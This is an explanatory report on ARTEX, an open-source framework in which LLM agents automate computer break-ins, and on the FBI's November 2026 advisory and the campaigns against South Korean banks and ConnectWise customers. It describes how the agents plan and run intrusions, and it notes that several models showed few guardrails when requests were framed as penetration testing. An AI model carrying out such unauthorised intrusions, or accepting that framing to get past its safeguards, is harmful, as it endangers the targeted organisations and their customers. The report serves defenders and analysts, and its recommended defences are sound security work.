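# The FBI's November 2026 warning about the ARTEX hacking tool and the CIA breach disclosed eleven days later

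## What ARTEX is and how the FBI issues cyber warnings

ARTEX is an open-source program in which AI agents carry out the steps of a computer break-in. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published an advisory saying that attackers were using it to automate intrusions. Eleven days later, on 24 November, the press reported a breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Officials believe the intruders used ARTEX. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early December they thought hackers tied to China were most likely responsible. No public report appears to say when the attackers got in, and the break-in may have been over before the FBI published its advisory. The dates alone therefore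 don't show that other parts of the government failed to act on the warning.

### How ARTEX works

Organisations have long paid for penetration tests, in which testers try to break into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an attacker does. The two sides agree in advance which machines may be tested, and the testers finish by writing a report for the owner. According to Help Net Security's *PentAGI*, testers rely on collections of specialised tools, manual coordination and runbooks (written procedures). The tools scan the system, and a person reads the results, decides which finding to pursue and picks the next tool.

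ARTEX uses a large language model (LLM) for that job, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The software sets the model up as several AI agents. An agent is a language model that is given a goal and a set of tools and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. According to *サイバー攻撃AIツール「ARTEX」とは* (村田, 2026), an article for the Japanese site ITmedia, the user enters the target, the goal and the limits on what the agents may touch. The user can give these instructions in ordinary language and doesn't have to write commands.

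村田 summarises an analysis of what happens next by ASEC, the security research team of the South Korean company AhnLab. An agent called Goals works out what the user wants to achieve. Planner chooses the next task. Worker picks a suitable tool, runs it and returns the result, which Planner uses to choose the following task. This loop replaces the tester who would read one tool's output before choosing another tool.

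ASEC also tested ARTEX in an isolated environment. The researchers gave it simple instructions, such as to break into the target and attack nothing else. With no further human help, the agents ran commands on the machine remotely, using methods that included a web server's file-upload function. AhnLab concluded that ARTEX could get from a public-facing service to the internal network behind it. The test is good evidence that the loop works unaided, but it is weak evidence of how often ARTEX would break into a guarded target, because no security staff were there to respond to alarms.

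The FBI's 13 November advisory, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), sorts ARTEX activity into the phases that analysts already use for human intruders. The agents begin with reconnaissance, mapping what the target exposes to the internet. They get in through a software flaw, a misconfiguration or a leaked password. They then set up a way to return, raise their level of access, survey the internal network, try to move from machine to machine and copy data out. Databases and mailboxes are typical targets, according to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026).

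Constantin writes that ARTEX typically bombards a target with exploits (code that takes advantage of a particular flaw) for known flaws that the owner has not patched. A competent human tester would try many of the same things, but the agents try them faster, and a small group of attackers can run them against several organisations at once.

The program contains no language model. Users connect one from an outside provider, and the FBI lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the options. In the attacker-controlled copies that analysts examined, Chinese models were the most common, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. The FBI attributes this to their capability, their low cost and a "lack of observable guardrails when framed for penetration testing". Guardrails are the safeguards that lead a model to refuse harmful requests. Any provider would find requests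 framed this way hard to judge, because a tester and a thief ask for the same actions and differ only in whether the owner has consented, which a typed request cannot prove. The limits that an ARTEX user enters can keep the agents on one target, but they are not evidence that anyone at the target agreed.

The speed has drawbacks for attackers. Joe Lin, chief executive of the US offensive cyber firm Twenty, told Nextgov/FCW that "you're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth", in remarks that Constantin quotes. A patient human intruder can spread the work over weeks to avoid notice, whereas ARTEX produces heavy traffic that may well trigger alerts. Even so, the FBI warns that defenders may have too little time to respond, since some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

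Several other tools work in a similar way. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) lists CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI, all of which Google's threat analysts have seen hackers use. According to Help Net Security, PentAGI has one agent that coordinates three specialist agents: a researcher, a developer that plans the attack and an executor that runs commands. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls such tools agentic offensive frameworks.

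### Release, withdrawal and copies

The developer published ARTEX on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, under the name "Autumn-27". The FBI dates the release to July 2026. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*, an account of research by the internet-scanning firm Censys, narrows that to late July. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) gives August. July is better supported, although the FBI took other figures in its advisory from Censys and may have taken the date from there too. The FBI traces malicious use back to at least August, so attackers adopted the tool quickly whichever release date is right.

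Greig, citing the Wall Street Journal, identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer, Autumn-27, had earlier written ScopeSentry, which Censys describes as a widely used Chinese platform for finding an organisation's internet-facing machines and scanning them for weaknesses. ARTEX added agents that act on the results of such scans. Within ten weeks it had drawn an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which GitHub users use to bookmark projects. Stars are a rough measure of attention, but they don't show how many people use a tool, because people can star a program without running it and attackers have little reason to star the programs they run.

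*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published by the security company CrowdStrike on 7 October, described a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which attackers had stolen data. A day later Autumn-27 posted a statement, and the code was removed from GitHub.

*Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the developer, Autumn-27, said the tool was meant to help enterprises and other organisations test and improve their security. Autumn-27 opposed any illegal use and accepted no responsibility for it, but did not explicitly address the attacks on the banks. The developer also said that ARTEX would become closed source, meaning its code would no longer be published, and would receive no more public releases or maintenance. 村田 reports the purpose as academic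 research, to support testing within an authorised scope. Cox quotes the developer as calling malicious use "entirely counter to my original intent".

Some evidence supports this account. The earlier ScopeSentry belongs to the same line of security work, and ARTEX asks its user for the permitted scope. According to Constantin, US officials and experts similarly told the New York Times that an engineer released a tool for defence and hackers adapted it for attack. Even if the tool was meant for defence, downloads were not restricted to defenders.

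The withdrawal had little effect on ARTEX's availability. Anyone who had downloaded the code still had it, and programmers had made forks, or copies that can be developed separately. Users also run ARTEX on their choice of machine and connect their own model, so the developer had no central service to switch off. By 15 October AhnLab was reporting that many operators were reusing ARTEX, modifying it and passing it on. On 23 November Cox reported that several people were still offering it to anyone who wanted it. The FBI also lists archived copies, localised variations and a commercial version, ARTEX PRO, as ways to get it. Similarly, The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the company ThreatBook discontinued CyberStrikeAI after attackers abused it, but independent forks stayed online.

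The number of ARTEX copies in use is uncertain. AhnLab identified 600 public internet addresses running the tool, mostly in places such as the United States, China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Lake (2026) reports in *ARTEX* that Censys counted 1,465 hosts in early November. The FBI's figure was over 1,600, which Greig also attributes to Censys. AhnLab and Censys may have searched in different ways, so the difference between their counts is poor evidence that use of ARTEX grew.

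It would also be wrong to assume that every one of these machines belongs to an attacker. TechRadar calls around 1,500 instances malicious, but the Censys findings it reports are more modest. About 650 of the hosts belonged to two groups of identically configured infrastructure, which leaves roughly 815 distinct installations. Only 155 hosts also ran a tool common in cyberattacks, and one of those tools, Cobalt Strike, is itself penetration testing software that criminals have adopted. The scan can also undercount installations, because the ARTEX console does not usually need to face the public internet and an outside scan misses any copy behind a firewall.

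### FBI alerts and other US cyber warnings

The advisory of 13 November was a FLASH (FBI Liaison Alert System), a type of alert the bureau uses to give organisations technical details of a current cyber threat. Much of a FLASH consists of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which are the methods an attacker uses, and indicators of compromise (IOCs), which are traces, such as network addresses or file names, that suggest an attacker has been present. Indicators go out of date quickly because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes, and they are of limited use against a tool that many unconnected groups run from different machines. Methods take longer to change, and knowing them is more likely to help against the next group.

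The FBI posts these alerts on the website of its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which also takes reports of online crime from the public. A FLASH is not binding. In the ARTEX alert, the bureau only "encourages organizations" to adopt the protective measures it recommends.

Other US warnings differ in who issues them, whom they address and whether they are binding. Several agencies sign a joint cybersecurity advisory, often the FBI, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and foreign partners. This lets them pool evidence, but more offices have to agree on the text before it goes out. The FBI's *Cyber Strategy* of September 2026 presents joint advisories as a way to help organisations that intruders have already hit and to let many more strengthen their networks beforehand. The FBI issued the ARTEX alert in its own name.

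An IC3 public service announcement is for the general public. It uses everyday language, usually concerns fraud or another crime against individuals, and has less of the technical detail a network administrator would need.

Federal law allows CISA to issue binding directives, which order federal civilian agencies to take a particular step, such as repairing a flaw or disconnecting a device by a set date. This power does not cover national security systems or certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so CISA could not have ordered every agency in this story to act on ARTEX. A directive also does not guarantee compliance. Security Affairs reported that researchers found federal agencies' remote server-management devices exposed to the internet despite a CISA directive against it.

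The ARTEX alert is marked TLP:CLEAR. TLP stands for Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. TLP:RED restricts information to the individuals who receive it. TLP:AMBER allows them to share it within their organisation and with its clients where they need to know, and a stricter form of amber excludes the clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing with the wider security community but not through public channels. TLP:CLEAR sets no limit, so a company could forward the ARTEX alert to its suppliers and a newspaper could print it. Attackers could also read it, which gives an agency issuing such an alert a reason to withhold some details. The label is not evidence that any particular agency received or read the alert.

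The FBI also warns victims directly, normally in private. In its strategy, it commits to notifying them when it finds that someone is targeting their device, network or account, and says it often reaches them before they know there is a problem. It wants to cut the time between detecting a threat and telling its partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes. The ARTEX alert became public on 13 November, but the FBI may have told particular organisations about the tool earlier.

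In its alert, the FBI describes ARTEX as working through "specialized super intelligence (SI) agents". An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for all AI, so the term does not imply ability beyond a human's. The "SI" models the FBI lists are commercial and openly available products such as Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Greig's paraphrase of the passage uses "AI agents".

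The other expression is "open source", which for software means that the code is public and anyone can read, copy and change it. That was true of ARTEX until October and remains true of the copies in circulation. Intelligence agencies use the phrase in an unrelated sense. Open-source intelligence is intelligence drawn from public or commercially sold material, such as newspapers, social media posts or commercial satellite images.

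### Four dates

Judging the warning requires keeping four dates separate. The warning date, 13 November, is when the FBI published its alert. The intrusion date is when attackers first got into the system, and the detection date is when the victim noticed them. The disclosure date, 24 November, is when the public learned of the breach.

The agencies had found the breach by the time the press reported it. The FBI's warning, which preceded the disclosure, could have come before the intrusion, between the intrusion and its detection, or after detection. An alert issued before an intrusion gives the victim a chance to keep the attackers out. If the attackers are already inside but unnoticed, an alert can still help the victim find them. After detection, it is mainly useful to other organisations.

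## August to early November 2026: the first ARTEX attacks and the first warnings

Security companies had been describing ARTEX attacks for more than five weeks when the FBI published its advisory. A government security team that read their reports could have started looking for the tool in October, well before the press reported the breach at the US intelligence agencies. Much of what the FBI later told the public came from these reports.

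The FBI dates malicious use of ARTEX to at least August, but the earliest campaign with a published start date appears to be one that Microsoft places in September. The attacks that first made the tool widely known began in South Korea late that month.

### South Korea and Japan

Between late September and early October, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions and copied personal data. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that Shinhan Bank disclosed a breach affecting 25,000 people and Yegaram Savings Bank disclosed one affecting 40,000. The FBI's advisory gives a total of roughly 67,000 without a breakdown, so the other 2,000 or so may come from smaller breaches elsewhere. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) also mentions breaches at Hana Bank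 and KB Kookmin Bank. The full number of victims was still unconfirmed in early October.

At one bank, the attacker got into a service that financial brokers use to check the progress of loan applications. At another, the entry point was a system that supports employees working on mobile devices. Banks may well guard systems for partners and staff less closely than the ones customers use. In some cases, the losses went beyond names and contact details. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the security news site BleepingComputer, mentions exposed credit card information and some system outages.

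The evidence that the attacker used ARTEX is unusually good because CrowdStrike found the attacker's own machines. The company linked all the attacks to a single internet address. The server at that address was running ARTEX and had an open directory, a folder that any visitor could read. The folder held a document with instructions in Chinese telling a language model how to carry out a penetration test. The document also contained a second address, in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main infrastructure. More open folders there held ARTEX configuration files and saved sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's program for having a model write and run code.

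These files record what the attacker was doing, so they are much better evidence than traffic that merely resembles ARTEX. According to Bot Mutiny, the targets in the files overlapped with the institutions already named in the news, and BleepingComputer considered this enough for a high-confidence link. CrowdStrike was slightly more cautious, saying the ARTEX server was "likely" used against the Korean institutions. The press accounts also don't separate the break-ins ARTEX carried out from any the attacker made with other tools. It is therefore safer to call ARTEX the campaign's main tool than to attribute every reported loss to it.

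ARTEX itself ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. Several headlines said that the attacker had used Claude, but Claude Code can run on models from other companies, and CrowdStrike found that some of the attacker's sessions used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. Bot Mutiny notes that BleepingComputer did not say which model powered the other sessions.

CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. It inferred the language from the Chinese prompts and from the fact that ARTEX was developed in China. The prompts are reasonable evidence, but anybody could download ARTEX, and its interface defaults to English and also comes in Korean, Spanish and Japanese (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*), so the choice of tool is not good evidence that the attacker speaks Chinese. CrowdStrike inferred the motive from questions the attacker had asked about marketplaces and Telegram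 groups that deal in stolen Korean data, but BleepingComputer found no specific plan to make money. The attacker may have stolen the data first and looked for a buyer afterwards.

The identity of the attacker is much less certain. In one session, the user asked for help with a security researcher's résumé, giving an age of 26 and a university in Guangdong, in southern China. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) says the attacker may fit this description, while Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) calls a China-based attacker likely. According to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026), CrowdStrike cannot confirm that the résumé describes the user, who might have been writing it for a friend or an invented person. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for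 China's foreign ministry, denied any knowledge of the incidents.

There is much less evidence about the attacks in Japan than about those in South Korea, so the Japanese cases deserve less confidence. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) mentions attacks on Japanese financial institutions, so reports linking them to ARTEX were public by 22 October. Greig's article of 13 November adds that the attacks caused a national scandal. Neither article dates the attacks, names a victim, describes the losses or explains how anyone recognised the tool. The Japanese cases do show that concern about ARTEX had spread beyond South Korea by late October.

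### ConnectWise Cloud Backup

ConnectWise is a US company whose software helps IT service firms manage their clients' systems. Its Cloud Backup product backs up data that organisations keep in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. To do this, it needs standing access to each customer's tenant, the organisation's own area of Microsoft 365. It gets this access through OAuth, a standard that lets an application use an account without knowing the password. An attacker who steals the application's own credentials can enter customers' tenants by posing as the backup service. Attacking a supplier to reach its customers is called a supply chain attack.

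On 21 October, Microsoft published *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), which blames Storm-0940 for the campaign. Microsoft considers the group aligned with the Chinese state and says it has been active since 2021 and mainly steals data. Microsoft gives "Storm" labels to groups that are still developing and may later receive a proper name.

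The group had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September. Just before the ConnectWise breach, in the four days to 14 October, Storm-0940 tried and failed to get into 327 accounts at eight organisations, according to Kapko (2026) in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. It used password spraying, which means trying common passwords on many accounts. On 15 October it turned to ConnectWise, working from the same infrastructure.

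ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity the same day, 15 October. On 17 October it discovered unauthorised access to the identities that its Cloud Backup applications use to sign in, and it took several cloud services offline. It began restoring them in phases a few days later.

The agents signed in to customers' tenants with those identities. In some, they also explored the directory of users and applications, changed privileged roles, and added their own credentials to applications, which could let them return after ConnectWise had replaced the stolen ones. Customers therefore had to check their own tenants for changes, as ConnectWise advised.

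It is unclear how many customers the attackers got into. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX to "reach more than 2,250 tenants". Coker and Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* both take this to mean that the group tried to sign in to that many. The FBI later made the stronger claim that the compromise "enabled access" to them. According to Kapko, Microsoft did not say how many customers the attackers had compromised, and cautioned that a successful sign-in did not necessarily mean they had seen or stolen data. The figure is best read as the number of tenants the group tried to enter. ConnectWise said it had no indication that the attackers had compromised existing backup archives, and no evidence that the incident affected its other products.

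Microsoft runs the service that the attackers were signing in to, so it could count the attempts and see changes inside customers' tenants. That evidence is almost as direct as a victim's own logs. Microsoft's attribution to Storm-0940, however, is an inference. Greig reports that Microsoft compared the internet addresses ConnectWise had published with those from its own investigations of the group and found that they matched. The match is fairly good evidence that the same infrastructure was behind both sets of attacks, although groups can share or rent servers. It does not by itself connect the people using the servers to the Chinese state.

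ConnectWise's chief executive agreed that "it appears that a China state-aligned group was responsible" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says*, 2026). The chief executive relied partly on Microsoft's analysis, so this is not a fully independent second opinion.

Microsoft's basis for naming ARTEX is less clear than CrowdStrike's in South Korea, where CrowdStrike had ARTEX configuration files from the attacker's server. Coker, Greig and Kapko all repeat Microsoft's finding that the group used the tool, but none of them explains how Microsoft recognised it. Microsoft may have equally good evidence that they don't report.

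### Where the three-hour figure comes from

The claim that some ARTEX intrusions reached privileged access in under three hours comes from Microsoft's report on Storm-0940. In its advisory, the FBI used the same footnote for this claim and for its description of the ConnectWise breach, so it appears to be repeating Microsoft's measurement rather than reporting its own.

IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) gives the fullest wording, reporting that in multiple attacks the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud infrastructure less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. Privileged access means administrative rights, such as the power to create accounts or change other users' permissions. An attacker with these rights can usually do serious damage, but may still need time to find and copy the data they want.

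The press accounts do not say which organisations these were or how many. Coker lists ConnectWise among the organisations where the group gained privileged access, "often" within three hours, but does not make clear whether ConnectWise was one of the fast cases. The accounts also do not say what counted as first targeting, which could matter a great deal in a supply chain attack. If the time was measured from the agents' first attempt on a customer's tenant, it would leave out the earlier work of breaking into ConnectWise.

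The figure also describes only some of the group's successes, and Greig quotes Microsoft as saying that "the majority of the targeting wasn't successful". The accounts don't give the time Storm-0940 needed for similar break-ins before it had ARTEX, so nobody can tell how much of the speed came from the tool and how much from weak targets or the group's five years of practice.

The three-hour figure is still useful to defenders because it shows that an organisation whose staff check security alerts once a day could lose control of its cloud accounts between checks. It should not be used to estimate how long an ARTEX attack takes, and applying it to other groups or to networks outside the cloud would require further evidence.

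### Speed, noise and familiar methods

Microsoft's figures also support the people who found ARTEX crude. During the four days of password spraying that ended on 14 October, the group caused more than 151,000 failed logons, about 111,000 of them on 11 October alone. Forty-eight accounts each received more than 1,000 failures. Nearly 98% of the activity consisted of lockout responses, which mean that the system has temporarily stopped accepting attempts on an account after too many wrong passwords. Most of the attempts were therefore on accounts that were already locked, where even a correct guess would normally have been useless.

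Hundreds of failures on one account are easy to spot, which supports Joe Lin's remark about lost stealth. Microsoft also described some quieter activity alongside the heavy traffic, which it called "broad, low-rate account spraying".

The widely quoted rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute needs care for the same reason. Kapko reports it twice, once as the peak of the failed password spraying and once as the pace at which the group reached the 2,250 tenants. Microsoft may have measured the same rate in both operations, or one operation's figure may have been wrongly applied to the other. The peak was also far above the average for the failed spraying, which was about 26 attempts a minute (151,000 over four days).

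The methods were also familiar, but the pace had changed. IntelFusions points out that Storm-0940 was already known for password spraying, attacking internet-facing applications and adding credentials to OAuth applications. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) quotes Microsoft's description of the group as "integrating agentic AI into existing offensive security workflows". CrowdStrike likewise wrote that the attacker in South Korea had combined AI tools with traditional ones.

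This is mostly good news for defenders, because familiar protections still matter. Strong passwords and lockouts appear to have held at the eight organisations where the spraying failed. But familiar attacks can do more harm when they take less effort. Microsoft observed that agents work through nights, weekends and holidays and can try several routes at once. An attacker using them can accept many failures, since each attempt takes little effort and a single success at a company like ConnectWise provides a route to its customers. Dustin Bolander, chief executive of the Microsoft 365 management platform CyberDrain, told Burke that the speed had removed "any margin of error" for IT service firms that have a poor grasp of security basics. He said such firms could often make mistakes and get by on luck in earlier years.

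### How widely attackers were using the tool

Microsoft said on 21 October that multiple groups in various regions were using ARTEX. The security company Zscaler published a report the same day. According to Greig, Zscaler found that attacks with the tool had gone far beyond South Korea and targeted dozens of industries in several countries.

On 29 October, CrowdStrike reported in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) that VAPOR PANDA had attacked multiple high-value targets with ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial language model. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" in its names for groups it links to China. The group's aim was espionage, whereas the attacker in South Korea apparently wanted money, so this was the more worrying precedent for a government agency.

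The number of separate groups is hard to establish because each security company uses its own names, and two names could refer to the same group. Arete, an incident response company, calls the actor behind the South Korean attacks Storm-3358 and distinguishes it from Storm-0940. CrowdStrike's VAPOR PANDA could be a third group, or one that Microsoft tracks under another name. IntelFusions wrote that Storm-0940 had no known aliases, but that was eight days before CrowdStrike's report.

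The other measure of use was Censys's count of exposed installations, which was 1,465 when Lake published it on 5 November and over 1,600 in the FBI's advisory. Users control ARTEX through a console, a web page that shows what the agents are doing. Censys regularly connects to machines across the internet and records how they respond. It found the consoles by a fingerprint, a feature of the response that other programs do not share (Alum, 2026, *Artex AI attack consoles*).

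A matching fingerprint is good evidence that a machine is running ARTEX, but it does not show who installed the program, whether they have attacked anyone or whether a target gave permission. The installer could be a professional tester, a student trying out a popular project or a researcher studying the tool. Alum also notes that many of the consoles sat on rented hosting set up from templates, so one customer may account for many of them. The location of a rented server is poor evidence of where its user lives.

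In South Korea, CrowdStrike could link an exposed server to a crime because its researchers had traced known attacks to an address, where they found ARTEX and records of the targets. Censys, which started from the program, had no particular victim to connect it to.

### Public warnings before 13 November

| Date | Who gave the warning | What it told readers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | South Korea's Financial Services Commission | Customers of the hacked firms should watch for phishing and loan scams |
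| 7 October | CrowdStrike | An attacker had used ARTEX to steal data from South Korean financial institutions |
| 15 October | AhnLab | Many operators were reusing, modifying and sharing ARTEX |
| About 17 October | Microsoft and other security companies | Attackers were reaching customers through ConnectWise Cloud Backup |
| 21 October | Microsoft | A group aligned with the Chinese state was using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations |
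| 21 October | Zscaler | The attacks went far beyond South Korea |
| 29 October | CrowdStrike | An espionage group was using ARTEX against high-value targets |
| 5 November | Lake, for Censys | More than 1,400 ARTEX installations were visible online |

The only official warning in this list came from the Korean regulator, which told bank customers how criminals might exploit the stolen data. This was sensible advice for the public, but it would not have helped security teams keep ARTEX out. Coverage of the early cases mentions no alert about the tool from a Japanese authority, and none from a US agency before 13 November. Governments may have warned organisations privately, or in notices that the international press did not report.

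Most of the early public warnings therefore came from private companies. Microsoft's report was probably the most useful to a government reader. It listed government and military organisations, defence companies and think tanks among Storm-0940's targets, and it described changes that security teams could look for in their own records, such as new credentials on existing applications. The report came out 23 days before the FBI's advisory. On the day of the report, Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, wrote on LinkedIn that "a wave of AI-driven cyberattacks" had been under way since early October and that ConnectWise was "one of many" cases.

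A busy official might discount reports from Microsoft and CrowdStrike, which sell security products and gain from customers' concern about new threats. Each company also sees mainly its own customers and the infrastructure it happens to find, so a reader would have had to combine several reports to learn that criminals and suspected state groups were using the same freely available program. Even so, anyone responsible for a government network could have found the essential facts by the end of October. It is not publicly known whether staff at the agencies that were later breached read any of these reports.

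### Amazon's study

Amazon, which can observe attacks on cloud accounts through its own cloud service, published its findings on 13 November, the same day as the FBI. Greig reports that Amazon found "disparate Chinese-nexus threat groups" using ARTEX, consistent with evidence from CrowdStrike and Microsoft that more than one actor was using it.

One operation stole credentials for AI models on a large scale. Providers normally charge for the models that ARTEX runs on, but the attackers ran their agents on stolen access keys, so the victims paid for the agents' search for more keys. This weakens one of the few natural limits on such tools, because noisy campaigns like Storm-0940's would cost attackers more if they had to pay for every failed attempt.

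Another campaign targeted cryptocurrency exchanges, which often check new customers' identities by asking them to show their faces on camera. The attackers tried to pass this check by using deepfakes, or artificial video of a person, in real time. Neither operation resembles the data thefts in South Korea or the sign-ins through ConnectWise, so Amazon was not just repeating the earlier cases.

CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, argued that frameworks like ARTEX had moved from experiments to "sustained, multi-objective offensive operations". The two campaigns support the claim that attackers were using the tool for several purposes, but they do not show how often it succeeded. Greig does not give the number of victims or say whether Amazon's evidence came from attackers' servers or from its customers' logs.

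The study usefully corroborates the earlier reports because it describes different operations. It is less clearly independent of the FBI, since Amazon and the bureau may have exchanged findings beforehand. They published on the same day, whether by coordination or coincidence, so the study gave no one an earlier warning than the FBI did.

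## 13 November: what the FBI advisory said

In FLASH-20261113-001, the FBI mostly repeated what security companies had already published about ARTEX. It added a long table of methods attackers had used, along with advice on blocking them, which probably made the alert more useful to security teams than most earlier reports. The FBI did not name any US agency as a victim or blame any country.

### The summary and the sectors

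The FBI wrote in its summary that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August. It cited the data thefts in South Korea and the ConnectWise compromise, and repeated Microsoft's finding that some intrusions had led to privileged access in under three hours.

The FBI listed ten targeted sectors: financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and legal services. Anyone responsible for a federal network could see that attackers were interested in organisations like theirs. But "government" could mean a US intelligence agency, a town council or a foreign ministry, and the FBI did not say which. It said only that campaigns were "targeting" these sectors, whereas Greig reported the same day that criminals and states were using the tool to breach government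 agencies.

The list contained little new. In October, IntelFusions and Greig had between them reported that Storm-0940, the group Microsoft blames for the ConnectWise compromise, was attacking organisations in eight of the FBI's ten sectors, including government and defence. Only healthcare and telecommunications were missing from their accounts. The list is therefore poor evidence that the FBI knew of government victims that Microsoft did not.

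### The five risks and the recommended defences

The FBI listed five risks under the heading "Observed Capabilities and Potential Uses", so the list mixes things attackers have done with things they could do. The FBI listed its recommended defences separately, and most of them help against more than one risk.

The FBI uses "accelerated multi-target operations" to mean that agents take over the slow parts of a break-in, so a small group can attack many organisations at once. One slow part is searching for records that a website fails to protect. On a badly built site, a customer who changes the account number in a request can see somebody else's file. An agent can try thousands of numbers, far more than a person would have the patience for. Reed (2026), in *SecBlog Weekly 012*, reports that the FBI recommends limiting the rate of requests and raising an alert when someone looks up records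 in sequence. These measures slow an attacker down, but the owner still has to make the site check that each user is allowed to see the record they request.

The FBI also says ARTEX is very good at exploiting systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications. It mentions partner portals, the servers behind mobile apps, sales-support systems and old services that are still running. One weakness found in such systems was an administrator password written into the code that a web page sends to every visitor's browser. The FBI recommends listing every internet-facing application, including minor ones, and scanning code for embedded passwords. Installing updates would not fix an embedded password. In *FBI ARTEX Alert*, Todd quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck, who says "no vendor ships a patch" for a password in code an organisation wrote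 itself. Hogue-Spears suggests giving every such application a named owner, because otherwise nobody is responsible for fixing it.

Under "supply chain compromise", the FBI warns that attackers can get into a large organisation through a weaker supplier. It says agents have used exposed cloud credentials to modify the systems that distribute an iPhone app. A common weakness is an outside application with more access than it needs. The FBI advises organisations to give such applications only the access they need, and to review sign-ins by applications separately from sign-ins by people. Hogue-Spears told Todd that Microsoft's sign-in service records the two in different logs, so a team that checks only the user logs could completely miss an attack like the one on ConnectWise's customers.

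The security company Barracuda described a similar case two days before the alert. According to Reed, Barracuda had given a cloud access key to an AI vendor, which kept it in a configuration file in its GitHub repository. An attacker used the key for about 44 hours on 1 and 2 November and reached several of Barracuda's internal systems, including stores of passwords and keys. Barracuda admitted that it should have retired the key. Giving the key only the access it needed would have limited the damage, and retiring it would have prevented the break-in.

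"Reduced barrier to entry" means that people with little expertise can run sophisticated attacks. The evidence for this is weaker than the FBI's wording suggests, but the recommended defences are sensible in any case. Some cloud services let developers upload a website's code with only a username and password, so an attacker with a leaked password can replace the code. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the FBI recommends turning off this basic form of sign-in where it is not required, and considering set-ups that make it harder to change a running website's files directly.

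Finally, the FBI warns of a "compressed detection window", meaning that attackers may finish before anyone responds to the alarms they set off. It recommends that organisations watch for new credentials on applications they already trust, because an attacker who has added credentials can still get in after a stolen password is changed.

An alert like this is only useful if someone has the authority to act on it. Reed advises organisations to approve the first step, such as disabling a key, in advance so that it takes minutes, and labels this as the newsletter's guidance, not the FBI's. Hogue-Spears told Todd that organisations should find out whether getting approval to disable a compromised application takes longer than an attack. This is probably the most useful addition to the FBI's advice, because an organisation could follow most of the other recommendations and still lose three hours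 waiting for approval.

### The methods table

The most detailed part of the alert is a table of the methods that the FBI calls "observed". The table follows MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that gives every attack technique a standard code, so a security team can look up each method and check whether its own tools would detect it.

The FBI lists fifteen methods for gaining initial access to a system. Some use weak, leaked or stolen credentials. Others exploit web applications that fail to check who is making a request or what a visitor is uploading. A few abuse the trust between an organisation and a partner, for instance by entering from the partner's cloud account.

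Reed found no new class of flaw in the table, and the FBI later referred to "familiar techniques" in a post on X that Stanton quotes. Todd adds that the listed entry points are not unpatched CVEs (catalogued flaws in particular products). The press, by contrast, described ARTEX as a tool that bombards targets with exploits for known, unpatched flaws. Both descriptions may be right for different attacks, but the FBI's table suggests that an agency could have been vulnerable even if it had installed every update.

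In the later stages, agents catalogued more than 110,000 entries in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's users and computers, and looked for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. They also tried to reach domain controllers, the servers that manage the directory and check sign-ins, but security software on the machines blocked them. The FBI recorded one set of failed attempts, which is good evidence that ordinary security software can stop the agents. It did not say how often such software failed, so Todd's conclusion that "where controls were deployed, they held" is too strong.

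The table also doesn't link the methods to particular victims or give success rates. It combines observations from separate attacks, and some methods may have appeared only once, so it works well as a checklist but doesn't show how a typical ARTEX attack unfolds.

### Indicators and advice for victims

Todd writes that the indicators included infrastructure from Storm-3358, Microsoft's name for a financially motivated campaign that was still active on 6 November, a week before the alert. The FBI advised organisations to look beyond the published addresses.

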